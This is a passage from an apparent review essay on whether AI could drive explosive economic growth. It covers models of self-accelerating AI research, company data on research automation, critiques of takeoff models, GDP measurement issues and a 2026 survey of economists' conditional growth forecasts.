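Suppose computing and labor start out equally important, and AI multiplies research labor by 1,000 while computing stays fixed. Research effort rises about 330-fold if σ is 2.58, and not at all if σ is zero.

Neither estimate is good enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on how much computing power the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the companies used for training, a ratio that a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. The second version uses that ratio to measure the number of experiments, so the number never changes in the data. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be "badly wrong". The first version has better data, but adding training compute to its equation reversed the answer, which should not have happened if that version described research correctly.

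Companies might also learn to get more from small experiments. If results from experiments a thousandth the size of a frontier training run carry over to full scale, the same computers can test a thousand times as many ideas. Whitfill and Wu hold this benefit constant, but if AI researchers kept getting better at designing small tests, it would grow and ease the computing bottleneck even with a low σ.

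### How strong the software loop is now

Two papers from the autumn of 2026 try to measure whether AI research is close to sustaining its own acceleration.

Tadepalli separates how many AI researchers a company can run from what those researchers are able to do. Models that count only the quantity of research imply that some number of first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models. Tadepalli considers that implausible. His model has two conditions in place of one:

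λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1.

Here η is how fast better technology increases the work AI researchers do per unit of computing, and μ is how fast it shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do. The company runs short of AI researchers if the first condition fails, and the tasks that only people can do limit the pace of research if the second fails.

Tadepalli estimates the first ratio at 1.07, with a 95 percent range of 0.45 to 2.52, and the second at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. An explosion happens in 49 percent of his simulations. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produce an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. He leaves out the computing that experiments need, so a low σ in Whitfill and Wu's sense would reduce these odds.

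With a ratio of 1.07, the explosion would also be very gradual. By the same arithmetic as the table above, if the first doubling of efficiency took a year, the explosion would be more than 20 years away. We therefore can't infer much about the next few years from AI research crossing the threshold, unless it does so by a wide margin.

Cunningham and colleagues use data on how much AI helps researchers today to ask whether AI's abilities would keep accelerating with no further growth in human labor or computing power. They measure those abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. For the acceleration to continue in their model, each one-point gain on the index has to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate the actual figure at about 9 percent since coding agents came out, based on engineers' reports of how much AI speeds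 up their work.

So the loop is currently too weak to sustain itself, though Cunningham and colleagues see signs that it is getting stronger and think it could pass the threshold soon. They call their calculation back-of-the-envelope. The result is compatible with Tadepalli's even odds, which concern whether the loop would sustain itself if recent trends continued, not whether it already does.

These studies are less independent than they look. Whitfill, Wu and Halperin are among Cunningham's coauthors, Halperin also worked on the innovation network paper, and Tadepalli takes much of his efficiency data from the same small literature.

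### Partial automation at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed, without human intervention, 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success also varied by type of work, with rates of 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

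Using 46 percent in a growth model as the share of research that AI has automated would be a mistake, because the figure covers only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. OpenAI warns that those choices may have changed since March. Its earlier post from September, *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents produced. More than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI still considers people central to AI development.

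By mid-August, agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday. OpenAI is trying to build an automated researcher by March 2028, but it doesn't expect research to speed up by as much, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become bottlenecks. Benjamin Jones makes the same argument.

A survey question in the November report comes closer to measuring the total effect. The median researcher said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount, or 30 percent of its computing power, to keep the best coding agents. Taken literally, the headcount answer means that 60 people with agents get as much done as 100 without them, a gain of about two thirds per person. But the question is hypothetical, and people may misjudge how much a tool helps them. The answers also imply that researchers value 1 percent of their computing power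 about a third more than 1 percent of their colleagues, which suggests that computing power is already an important limit.

Salvaggio describes a report that Anthropic commissioned from METR, an outside organization. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in the past year as they would previously have done in two, and it attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI help with writing code, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic removed the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders can't check the figure. If the figure is right, AI has sped up research a lot, but research could stay at twice its old speed without accelerating further.

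The OpenAI data give some support to each side. Success rates ranging from 25 to 79 percent fit a bottleneck model, in which the slowest steps set the pace. But the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents could not finish alone fell from 77 to 54 percent in seven months, while Jones and Tonetti's figure for the decline in remaining human tasks across the whole economy is 1.7 percent a year. The two measures aren't equivalent, but if the automation of AI research continued at anything like the faster rate, it could meet Davidson and colleagues' condition that automation outpace the bottlenecks.

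### From faster AI progress to faster GDP growth

Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI might have little effect on GDP at first. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making training code more efficient, from the broad ones that most jobs require. AI could become extremely good at narrow tasks while its broad abilities improve slowly, especially if those depend on data available only from real workplaces.

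Trammell and Korinek reach a related conclusion in their review of growth models. Automating production alone, so that machines can make more machines, would raise growth dramatically. Automating research as well would speed up this change, but automating research alone might not cause it, because people or machines would still have to build the new designs.

Automating AI research may affect growth forecasts mainly by bringing forward the date when AI can do other work. Under GATE's default settings, crossing the FLOP gap to full automation takes 5.9 years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Korinek estimated. It would take 4.2 years if automated research doubled the pace of software progress. That difference would barely change the forecast of an economist who expects full automation in the 2060s for other reasons. A true software explosion, however, could remove most of the wait.

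AI could also raise GDP growth by speeding up research in medicine, energy and manufacturing. Acemoglu leaves this channel out, and Korinek and colleagues find that its effect is small through 2030. Bloom and colleagues estimate that doubling research effort across the whole economy would eventually raise productivity by only about 25 percent, which helps explain why the gains are limited. AI would have to multiply research effort many times over, and keep doing so, to produce explosive growth through this channel.

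## From capable AI to measured GDP

Automated research could bring very capable AI sooner, but Moll and Imas argue that capable AI would not be enough for double-digit growth. They call themselves "extremely bullish on AI" and think an explosion in its abilities has already started. Yet their baseline for growth in advanced economies is only 4 to 5 percent a year over the next 10 to 15 years, and they have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033.

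They accept that a textbook growth model can produce an explosion once machines replace labor. Their objection is that such models make five assumptions about the real economy:

- AI automates work quickly and in every part of the economy;
- people keep spending heavily on the things AI has automated;
- somebody can buy the output, and firms invest to produce it;
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value;
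- AI automates research, so technology improves explosively.

Moll and Imas say that all five assumptions must hold. If each had a 70 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be 17 percent, but they are linked, since AI that can do research could also help design robots and new drugs. Fast growth doesn't strictly require the research assumption, because Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy grows 18 percent a year with no improvement in technology. The assumption still affects when fast growth could arrive, which matters here since Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100.

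Their baseline doesn't come from a model, and they say it isn't a forecast, but it does allow for a gradual start. If growth stays at 2 percent for five years, the economy has to grow 6 percent a year for the next ten to double by year 15, or 25 percent a year to become ten times as large.

Moll and Imas point out that only the most extreme of the three scenarios by Korinek and colleagues produces double-digit GDP growth. In that scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth rises to 15 percent a year. The result also supports the takeoff modelers' case, because it shows that double-digit growth doesn't require AI to do everything if automation happens within a few years.

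### How quickly firms can use AI

In many growth models, firms start using a machine as soon as it can do a task cheaply enough. Real firms first have to connect the machine to their records, reorganize the work around it and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Moll and Imas therefore object to comparing AI with a million new workers. Most new workers can do a whole job, and they also spend their wages.

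Aschenbrenner argues that AI will speed up its own adoption by becoming a "drop-in remote worker". An agent that uses a computer the way a person does would need little special software, could learn a job from the company's files and could do much of the integration itself. This is plausible for office work, but AI can't remove barriers such as medical licensing requirements or customers' distrust.

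AI that can do every task in a firm may still be unable to run one. Imas and several coauthors distinguish two thresholds, competence at individual tasks and coordination within firms, according to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026). Until AI crosses the second, managers have to divide up the work and combine the results, so their time limits how much AI a firm can use.

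Takeoff modelers have a better answer to the objection that explosive growth requires automating the whole economy. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* reruns Davidson's compute-centric model with a permanent cap on the share of tasks AI can do.

| Cap on tasks AI can do | Peak growth of world output | Years of double-digit growth |
|---|---|---|
| none | 85% a year | from 2037 on |
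| 80% | 44% | 2038 to 2052 |
| 60% | 23% | 2038 to 2048 |
| 40% | 12% | 2044 to 2049 |
| 20% | 6% | none |

Growth can be very fast for a decade even if people keep 40 percent of tasks forever. But the model only caps what AI can do, and doesn't include the years firms may take to start using it. GATE also leaves out slow adoption, and Erdil and Besiroglu represent delay only as slower investment. These models show what happens if adoption is fast, but don't estimate how fast it will be.

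### What people buy when machines make things cheap

Automation raises total growth only as long as people spend a good part of their income on what machines produce. Suppose the output of automated goods grows 30 percent a year and everything else grows 1 percent. If each accounts for half of spending, the economy grows 15.5 percent. If automated goods become so cheap that they account for only a tenth of spending, the economy grows 3.9 percent, slightly below Moll and Imas's baseline.

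Baumol effects are one reason for such a shift. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas (2026) emphasizes another reason, that people want different things as they get richer. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2 percent do now, although Americans eat more. Imas cites research by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri that attributes over 75 percent of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and about a quarter to changing prices. Spending could therefore move away from automated goods even if AI were equally good at making everything.

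Imas expects spending to move toward "relational" goods and services, such as teaching, nursing, childcare and hospitality, which people value partly because a person provides them. Starbucks automated more of its coffee-making to cut costs, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. In an experiment with art prints, people valued a human-made print 44 percent more when it was the only copy, but an AI-generated one only 21 percent more. Coffee and prints are a small part of most budgets, so this evidence shows that the preference exists but not that it could slow a whole economy.

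The Stanford economist Philip Trammell replied in the comments on the essay that rich people have spent more than poor people on human performers and similar services since the Dark Ages. People today are hundreds of times richer than people were then, yet the share of spending that goes to human performers is still close to zero because inventors kept creating other things to buy. Trammell argued that AI would speed up the invention of new products, so the purchases of today's billionaires are a poor guide to what everyone will want later. This is a strong argument about the long run, but over 15 years it depends on how soon AI produces new goods that people prefer to human company and attention.

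Spending can also shift toward scarce physical inputs, such as land and energy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* predicts an intelligence explosion but expresses doubt about explosive GDP growth. It argues, among other things, that producing 30 times as much GDP would take more of the resources we now use than the world has. But an economy growing 3 percent a year would also be 30 times as large after 115 years, so even at ordinary growth rates, the economy must eventually change which resources it uses. At 30 percent a year, it would have 13 years to make the same change.

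Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* describes an estimate of the physical limits on growth. The estimate is based on input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry and so show how much steel, electricity and machinery it takes to make more of each. If AI and robots made labor free, the physical economy could by this estimate double about once a year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. The interview also argues that scarce raw materials aren't a hard barrier and that a fast-growing economy would build cheap, disposable infrastructure.

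This estimate is a serious answer on materials and construction because it starts from how industries use each other's products. But it assumes free labor, which has to include physical labor, so it describes an economy that already has many capable robots. Much of Moll and Imas's doubt concerns the years before that.

### Buyers and investors

In an earlier essay, Imas showed that the economy could shrink if AI replaced most workers and wages collapsed, because displaced workers would have no money to buy what the machines produce and the machines' owners would already have everything they wanted. He now thinks this is less likely. People want status and exclusivity partly because others lack them, so the rich don't run out of things to want. He therefore argues that the taste for human-provided goods supports total demand, even though it also moves spending away from the fastest-growing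 sectors.

Takeoff modelers usually rely on rising incomes to create demand. Erdil and Besiroglu's comparison with the living standard of the richest residents shows how much people would like to buy, but people also need the income to pay for it. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, workers' share of all income falls from 60 to 45 percent, and almost a fifth of cognitive workers have no job. At that share, total wages fall unless GDP rises by a third, which takes about two years at 15 percent growth. GATE can't be used to test this problem, because its planner divides output on everyone's behalf.

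Owners of machines can also create demand by buying more machines, in which case growth depends on how much of their income they reinvest. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026) reports on a model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania, in which annual growth is 11.7% or 2.2% depending on how saving responds. Two economists who agreed completely about AI's abilities could therefore still differ by more than nine percentage points in their growth forecasts.

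AI investment gives some idea of what investors expect. Wachter and Wachter (2026) assume that the last dollar of AI investment just breaks even, and calculate that productivity would have to rise by a factor of about 2.7 to justify current spending. If that took 15 years, growth would be about 7 percent a year, above Moll and Imas's baseline but still in single digits. The calculation shows what would make the investment worthwhile, but investors have been wrong about new technologies before.

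### Cyberattacks and crowded laboratories

GATE doesn't include losses from cyberattacks, so it has no counterpart to Moll and Imas's assumption about them. By simple arithmetic, an attack that stopped all production for a week would reduce that year's output by about 2 percent. In a fully automated economy with constant returns, attacks that destroyed 5 percent of the capital stock every year would lower growth by about 5 points. To bring growth down from 30 percent to single digits, attacks would have to destroy more than 20 percent of the capital stock each year.

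Direct damage from cyberattacks would have to be enormous to rule out explosive growth on its own. Fear of attacks might matter more, because a bank or power company that doesn't trust AI agents will keep them away from its most important systems. Far fewer incidents could slow adoption in this way.

In a conversation with Epoch AI, Trammell pointed out that standard growth models leave out a limit on the speed of automated research. The models let progress become arbitrarily fast if there are enough researchers, but no number of engineers could improve an assembly line by more than a certain amount in five minutes, because people can't divide a project into ever smaller pieces and still coordinate. He thinks AI could loosen this limit. A larger AI system could keep track of a whole project by itself, so research that now needs a big team would lose less time to communication.

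Trammell also raises the problem that Bazzichi and colleagues model, in which competitors overtake inventors sooner and research becomes less profitable. He sees signs of this in the market for language models, where customers quickly switch to whichever is best. He still considers a shortage of researchers the more important constraint overall, so this calls for caution about Moll and Imas's fifth assumption but doesn't refute it.

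### When checking becomes the scarce input

Firms may also be unable to use all the work AI can produce because somebody has to check it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* builds a theory of growth on this problem. It compares the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing gets cheaper, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on human time and experience. As the cost of automation falls faster than the cost of verification, AI can do more and more work that people can't afford to check.

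The paper uses this gap to explain which AI products succeeded first. People can judge a chat reply, an image or a short piece of code in seconds, but not a bridge design or a year-long investment plan. The paper also argues that the supply of good checkers will shrink, because experts develop their judgment by doing routine work as juniors, and AI is taking over that work.

If people have to check everything, and checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, each person can approve at most ten times as much as they could produce. That would still allow growth of 16.6 percent a year for 15 years. If checking takes a third as long, the limit is three times as much, or 7.6 percent a year. Checking could therefore hold growth below 10 percent a year over Moll and Imas's horizon, but only if it remains fairly slow for most kinds of work.

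AI could do some of the checking too, but the paper warns that this creates false confidence because AI systems may share blind spots. That is a real danger for open-ended work, but a smaller one where software can test the result. Carollo and colleagues cite AI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, as a sign that AI is speeding up research, and a computer checked that proof. In a task-based model, verification is a bottleneck that, like any other, limits growth only until machines can do it well.

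Firms might instead skip the checking. The paper predicts that competition will push them toward this, because a firm gains from cheap unverified work while others bear much of the risk. It calls the result a "Hollow Economy", in which recorded output grows explosively but much of it isn't what people wanted, so GDP would overstate progress.

### What real GDP measures

Nominal GDP adds up what buyers spend on final goods and services. To get real GDP, statisticians remove the effect of price changes. When prices move a lot, the result depends heavily on which year's prices they use.

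A hypothetical economy sells only haircuts and legal advice from AI. In the first year, people buy 100 haircuts and 100 advice sessions at $10 each. In the second year, advice costs $1 and people buy 500 sessions, while haircuts cost $15 and people still buy 100. Total spending is $2,000 in both years, so nominal GDP hasn't changed. Real output triples when measured at the first year's prices but rises by only 25 percent at the second year's. US statisticians take the geometric average of these two growth factors, 3 and 1.25, which gives real growth of 94 percent.

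Real GDP reflects the gains from falling prices only if statisticians record the price drops. Suppose a lawyer used to charge $100 for advice that AI now offers for $1. If statisticians treat the AI service as a separate product, the 99 percent price cut never enters the price index, and real GDP leaves out most of the gain.

New goods cause a deeper problem because they have no earlier price. Trammell illustrates it with an economy that consumes only horses. A normal index counts ten horses as twice as much consumption as five, and it rises without limit as horses are added. But someone in that economy may be worse off than a middle-class American today no matter how many horses they own. If so, no number of horses equals the American's consumption, and a single figure for growth between the two economies has no clear meaning.

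Real GDP could therefore understate a transformation. If AI led to a cure for Alzheimer's disease, GDP would include what patients paid for the drug, and could even fall if they then needed less nursing care. GDP could also overstate a transformation. If AI produced vast amounts of familiar goods, measured growth could be explosive long after people stopped caring about having more of them. A forecast of 30 percent annual GDP growth is therefore different from a forecast that life will improve by 30 percent a year, and Moll and Imas's doubts apply only to GDP.

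Accounting rules also distort measured GDP. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) explains that the statistics count spending on data centers as investment, while companies often record the cost of training models and refining data as a current expense. GDP then includes the data center but leaves out much of the value of the trained model inside it. The data can overstate AI's immediate contribution while missing its wider benefits.

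The AI sector can also grow very fast without adding much to total GDP. The newsletter Import AI describes a paper by economists from the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada that puts growth of the US "AI economy" at 2,000 percent a year. That economy is still small, and AI services that businesses buy to make other products count in GDP only through the value of those products.

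### The American economy in 2026

So far, AI has affected US spending much more clearly than productivity. Carollo and colleagues find that investment in data centers has climbed sharply and that demand for memory chips and other components has pushed up their prices. Software prices have also risen, and together these increases have raised overall inflation. Effects on jobs are small and mixed, with some signs of harm to workers early in their careers.

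In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how much the boom has raised US GDP. Data center construction alone has raised GDP by about 0.3 percent. The effect is small because the United States imports most of the equipment, and imports don't count toward its GDP. Adding the rise in stock prices, which makes households richer and more willing to spend, brings the total to about 0.6 percent.

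These figures measure extra demand. Building a data center adds to GDP whether or not it ever makes anyone more productive. Furman's simulation leaves out productivity gains, though he thinks a small gain is becoming visible "if you squint". US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues attribute this mostly to causes that predate generative AI. In late November, Wolfers (2026) wrote in *AI Won't Fix Our Debt* that the AI productivity boom had yet to arrive.

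Firms report similar results. *Russells Teapot*, Storm's fierce critique of the AI industry, cites a survey by Yotzov and colleagues of 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 80 percent reported no measurable effect of AI on employment or productivity over the past three years. Much of that period came before AI agents could do long tasks, so the survey is better evidence about early chatbots than about current systems.

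AI is not yet adding several percentage points a year to measured US productivity growth, and investment is far below the level in GATE's default simulation. But smaller effects are harder to detect. Productivity growth often changes by a percentage point from one year to the next for reasons unrelated to AI, so it would be hard for many years to distinguish an effect of 0.07 points a year, as Acemoglu expects, from one of 0.3 points.

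We also can't tell from the totals why the effect is small. AI may not yet be reliable enough, firms may be slow to reorganize, or the statistics may be missing some of the gains. An economy that adopts AI slowly and one whose takeoff starts in 2029 would have nearly the same figures for 2026. Carollo and colleagues find little effect so far, but think it likely that AI will eventually have large and lasting effects on productivity.

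## Forecasts of what will happen and forecasts of what would happen if AI could do most work

AI could have small effects this decade and enormous ones later, so a low forecast and a high one don't always contradict each other. Most growth economists make unconditional forecasts for the next five or ten years. Many takeoff modelers instead make conditional forecasts of what would follow once AI can replace human labor, and say less about when that will happen. Someone who thinks AGI is unlikely before 2035 could expect AI to add 0.1 percentage points to annual growth until then and still agree that AGI would bring growth of 30 percent.

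Some modelers seem to be answering different questions. In GATE's default simulation, the world economy is growing 30 percent a year by 2035. But its lead author, Ege Erdil, doesn't predict that growth in the United States will average 30 percent over the next ten years, according to a quote in Cunningham. Erdil expects such growth later and acknowledges that the model may be wrong. Acemoglu doubts that AGI is near. Cunningham concluded in 2025 that the dispute "is about the AI, not about the economics".

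### The condition behind each forecast

The table below sorts the main estimates by what they assume. It includes two more from Cunningham's compendium. In one, for the European Central Bank (ECB), AI raises TFP in the euro area by 2.9 percent over ten years. In the other, from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), AI raises output by almost 30 percent.

| Forecast | Condition | Period | Outcome measured |
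|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | none, but AI's abilities stay close to those in early studies | ten years | US TFP |
| IMF | none, with similar inputs | five years | productivity in Europe |
| ECB | none, with the same method | ten years | euro area TFP |
| Arnon | none, but firms adopt AI as they did earlier technologies | to 2075 | US productivity and GDP |
| Goldman Sachs | businesses have widely adopted AI | ten years from then | US labor productivity |
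| BIS | AI adds 1.5 points a year to productivity growth | ten years and beyond | output |
| Korinek and colleagues | one of three paths for AI's abilities and use | to 2030 | US GDP and productivity |
| Korinek and Suh | machines can do every task after 5 or 20 years | long run | growth of total output |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | AI that can broadly replace human labor | to 2100 | chance of 30% growth in world output |
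| GATE | enough computing power automates every task, and investors know it | from 2025 | growth of world output |

The BIS took its 1.5-point productivity gain from Goldman Sachs and from Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, then worked out how such a gain would affect output and inflation. Counting the BIS figure as a separate forecast of AI's effect on productivity would therefore count the earlier forecasts twice.

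Goldman Sachs notes that past productivity booms began about 20 years after a technological breakthrough, when about half of businesses had adopted the technology. If generative AI followed that pattern from 2022, the extra 1.5 points a year would begin in the early 2040s, after most of the other unconditional forecasts end.

### How a low forecast can contain a high one

To turn conditional forecasts into an unconditional one, a forecaster weights each by the probability of its condition. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 3 percent chance that AI will soon be able to do all human work. She accepts Korinek and Suh's growth rate of 18 percent if that happens and expects 2 percent otherwise. Her average forecast is

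0.03 × 18% + 0.97 × 2% = 2.5%.

She agrees completely with Korinek and Suh about the economics of AGI, but her published forecast looks like business as usual.

A median forecast can reflect the chance of AGI even less than an average does. If she raised the probability of AGI to 40 percent, her average forecast would be 8.4 percent, but her median would still be only about 3 percent, assuming that growth without AGI varies around 2 percent with a standard deviation of one point.

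A small chance of fast growth also matters more over long periods, because growth compounds. If an economy has a 3 percent chance of growing 18 percent a year for 30 years, and otherwise grows 2 percent a year, it ends up about six times as large on average, compared with 1.8 times if 2 percent growth is certain. Most of that average comes from the unlikely case, in which the economy becomes 143 times as large.

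If this explained the gap between the camps, economists who assumed very capable AI should forecast growth close to what takeoff modelers expect.

### The 2026 survey

Karger and colleagues tested this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. From mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average. Respondents forecast the US economy first without any conditions, then under each of three scenarios of AI progress by the end of 2030. They also estimated how likely each scenario was.

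The last two columns of the table show the economists' average probability for each scenario and their median forecast of annual GDP growth from 2045 to 2049 if that scenario happens.

| Scenario | Research and office work | Physical work | Probability | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI reviews literature like a capable PhD student and does half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day | robots load dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% | 2.0% |
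| Moderate | AI does almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days and could replace most customer service staff | robots do dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis drive anywhere people can | 47.4% | 2.8% |
| Rapid | AI outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and bookkeeper, runs companies like a very good CEO and finishes years of research in months or days | robots do the full range of factory work and fix the plumbing in any home | 14.0% | 3.5% |

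An ability counts only if AI is as reliable as a professional and costs no more than the professional's salary. The scenarios describe what AI can do, and Karger and colleagues reminded respondents that regulation, social norms or slow integration could delay its use.

Weighting the three conditional forecasts by their probabilities gives 2.6 percent, close to the economists' unconditional median of 2.5 percent, so their answers are consistent. But an economist who became certain of rapid progress would raise the forecast only from 2.5 to 3.5 percent, which closes one point of a gap of more than 27 points with GATE. At 3.5 percent growth, the US economy would be 25 percent larger in 2050 than in the unconditional forecast.

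The 3.5 percent figure is somewhat uncertain. Karger and colleagues gave extra weight to experienced and North American economists, who were underrepresented among the respondents. Without this weighting, the figure is 4.0 percent, which is also the median for economists and AI experts together.

The study's figures for 2030 are a weaker test because most of the growth they cover would come before AI reached the abilities in the scenario. The median economist forecast growth of 3.3 percent with rapid progress, but that forecast covers the five years from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030, and the scenario describes AI at the end of 2030.

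Economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption to explain why such capable AI would change growth so little, giving electricity, cars and personal computers as examples. According to the study's summary, others mentioned an aging population, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centers. Some doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth.

### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about its effects

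Karger and colleagues also measured what the economists disagreed about. They pooled the forecasts and divided the total variance, a measure of how spread out the forecasts are, into four parts. For growth from 2045 to 2049, the shares were:

- 75.3 percent from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario;
- 19.4 percent from disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario;
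- 5.0 percent from each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen;
- 0.3 percent from disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen.

The first and third parts are uncertainty an economist would have even if everyone agreed. Almost all of the remaining 19.7 percent is disagreement about AI's effects. This contradicts Cunningham's conclusion, at least for the economists in the sample.

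In the paper's worked example, which illustrates the opposite result, one imaginary forecaster gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance and expects 8 percent growth if it happens. Another gives it a 10 percent chance and expects 6 percent growth. Both expect about 2 percent growth without rapid progress. Disagreement about which scenario will happen then accounts for 11 percent of the variance, and disagreement about the scenarios' effects accounts for 3 percent.

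The real economists also disagreed a lot about AI progress. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a probability below 17 percent, and another quarter gave it 60 percent or more. This disagreement adds little to the variance because they expected similar growth in every scenario. It contributes roughly

(difference in growth between scenarios)² × (variance of the probabilities).

In the pooled forecasts for 2045 to 2049, rapid progress raises average growth by only about 1.4 percentage points. If the economists kept their probabilities but expected rapid progress to add 27 points, the variance attributed to the timing of AI progress, now 0.3 percent of the total, would be several hundred times as large, about equal to the study's entire variance for that period. Timing therefore matters a great deal to anyone who expects AI to have large effects. Most of these economists don't expect that,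 so the small share in the decomposition doesn't show that timing is unimportant.

Karger and colleagues also cap growth forecasts at 10 percent in the pooled results so that outliers don't dominate the variance. The cap is reasonable for describing typical economists, but it removes much of the difference between a forecast of 10 percent and one of 30 percent. The decomposition is therefore better evidence about disagreement among economists than about the gap between them and takeoff modelers. The conditional forecasts are more informative about that gap, and they suggest that most of it would remain even if everyone expected rapid progress.

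### Rapid progress and full automation

Takeoff modelers can object that the rapid scenario falls short of full automation. In it, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, but people still set the overall direction, so the tasks left to them could limit growth.

But the bottlenecks would have to be extremely tight to explain a forecast of 3.5 percent. If people still did a tenth of all tasks, even Jones and Tonetti's low σ of 0.3 would let the economy grow to 27 times its size, given unlimited AI labor and enough new capital. Reaching a third of that limit, or nine times its size, between 2030 and 2050 would take growth of almost 12 percent a year. The economists' forecasts for rapid progress imply that the economy would roughly double in those 20 years.

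The cost condition is a better objection, because the rapid scenario doesn't guarantee AI labor cheap enough for explosive growth. An AI system that costs $60,000 a year to run, about as much as many professionals earn, would meet the survey's definition. If most of that cost were chips that last three years, the equipment for one AI worker would cost about $180,000. Erdil and Besiroglu's own formula then gives growth of only about 5 percent a year, before subtracting wear and tear.

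This helps explain low forecasts for the years around 2030 better than it does those for the late 2040s. If the price of computing halved every 2.5 years, as Erdil and Besiroglu estimate, the same equipment would cost about $18,000 within nine years, and their formula would give 26 percent growth. The survey doesn't specify what happens to AI after 2030, so respondents had to decide whether costs would keep falling.

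### Whether the medians hide explosive forecasts

Median forecasts may not show that some economists give explosive growth a serious chance, so Karger and colleagues also asked for the 10th and 90th percentiles of each forecast. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median economist put these at 1 and 7 percent growth for 2045 to 2049, which implies only a 10 percent chance of growth above 7 percent. Three quarters of the economists put the chance of growth above 10 percent at no more than one in ten.

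Erdil and Besiroglu give roughly even odds of explosive growth after AGI. Their forecast covers several more decades than the economists' forecasts do, but most of the economists give much lower odds even to growth a third as fast.

About a quarter of the economists expected larger effects, with growth of at least 5 percent between 2025 and 2030 if AI progress is rapid. One economist entered 20 percent growth as a best case of "material utopia for all", but noted that such numbers become somewhat meaningless.

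### How seriously respondents took the condition

The sharpest criticism comes from Bayesian Investor, a superforecaster who took part. In *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), Bayesian Investor reports giving rapid progress a 49 percent chance in a similar survey and forecasting US growth of 32 percent a year from 2030 to 2050. After an earlier forecasting tournament, the author had expected to disagree with the other participants, but was still shocked by how much.

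Bayesian Investor suspects that many respondents imagined AI progress stopping around 2030, just before it would have forced them to make unusual predictions. The post also questions whether forecasters can separate AI's abilities from its adoption over long periods. Established firms may be slow to use AI, but AI that can run a company could help start new firms that replace the established ones.

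Some of the economists' other answers support this criticism. Even with rapid progress, they expected white-collar workers to make up about 20 percent of the labor force in 2050, the same share as today. By then, AI would have outperformed every paralegal and bookkeeper for 20 years, and the economists expected people to use it for 62 percent of work hours. Strong regulation or a lasting preference for human workers could explain these answers, but it's hard to see why those forces would leave the white-collar share almost unchanged.

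The survey's design may have helped keep the growth forecasts low. Its forecasting page prominently displayed past growth rates, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have relied on them too much. They also asked experts to review answers that looked inconsistent or extreme, which typically lowered the growth forecasts slightly. When respondents departed from the scenarios, they most often assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. Those who did so were forecasting the effects of less complete automation than the rapid scenario describes.

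More specific conditions would leave forecasters less room for interpretation. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters how fast AI progress would accelerate, and how society would change, under several hypothetical developments in AI. A similar survey about economic growth could specify what an AI worker costs and how many the world's computers can run.

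### Economists and AI-company employees

Most of the study's results combine the 27 AI-company employees with the 25 policy researchers as "AI experts". The table compares their median answers with those of the other groups. The last row gives the range of answers from the middle half of respondents.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of rapid progress | 10% | 15% | 10% | 19% |
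| Growth 2045–49, no condition | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Growth 2045–49, rapid progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Middle half, rapid progress | 3.0 to 4.5% | 3.1 to 10.0% | 2.6 to 5.0% | 3.1 to 7.0% |

The typical AI expert's growth forecast is much closer to the typical economist's than to GATE's. The two groups differ more in their highest forecasts. Assuming rapid AI progress, a quarter of the AI experts expected growth of 10 percent or more, while a quarter of the economists expected 4.5 percent or more.

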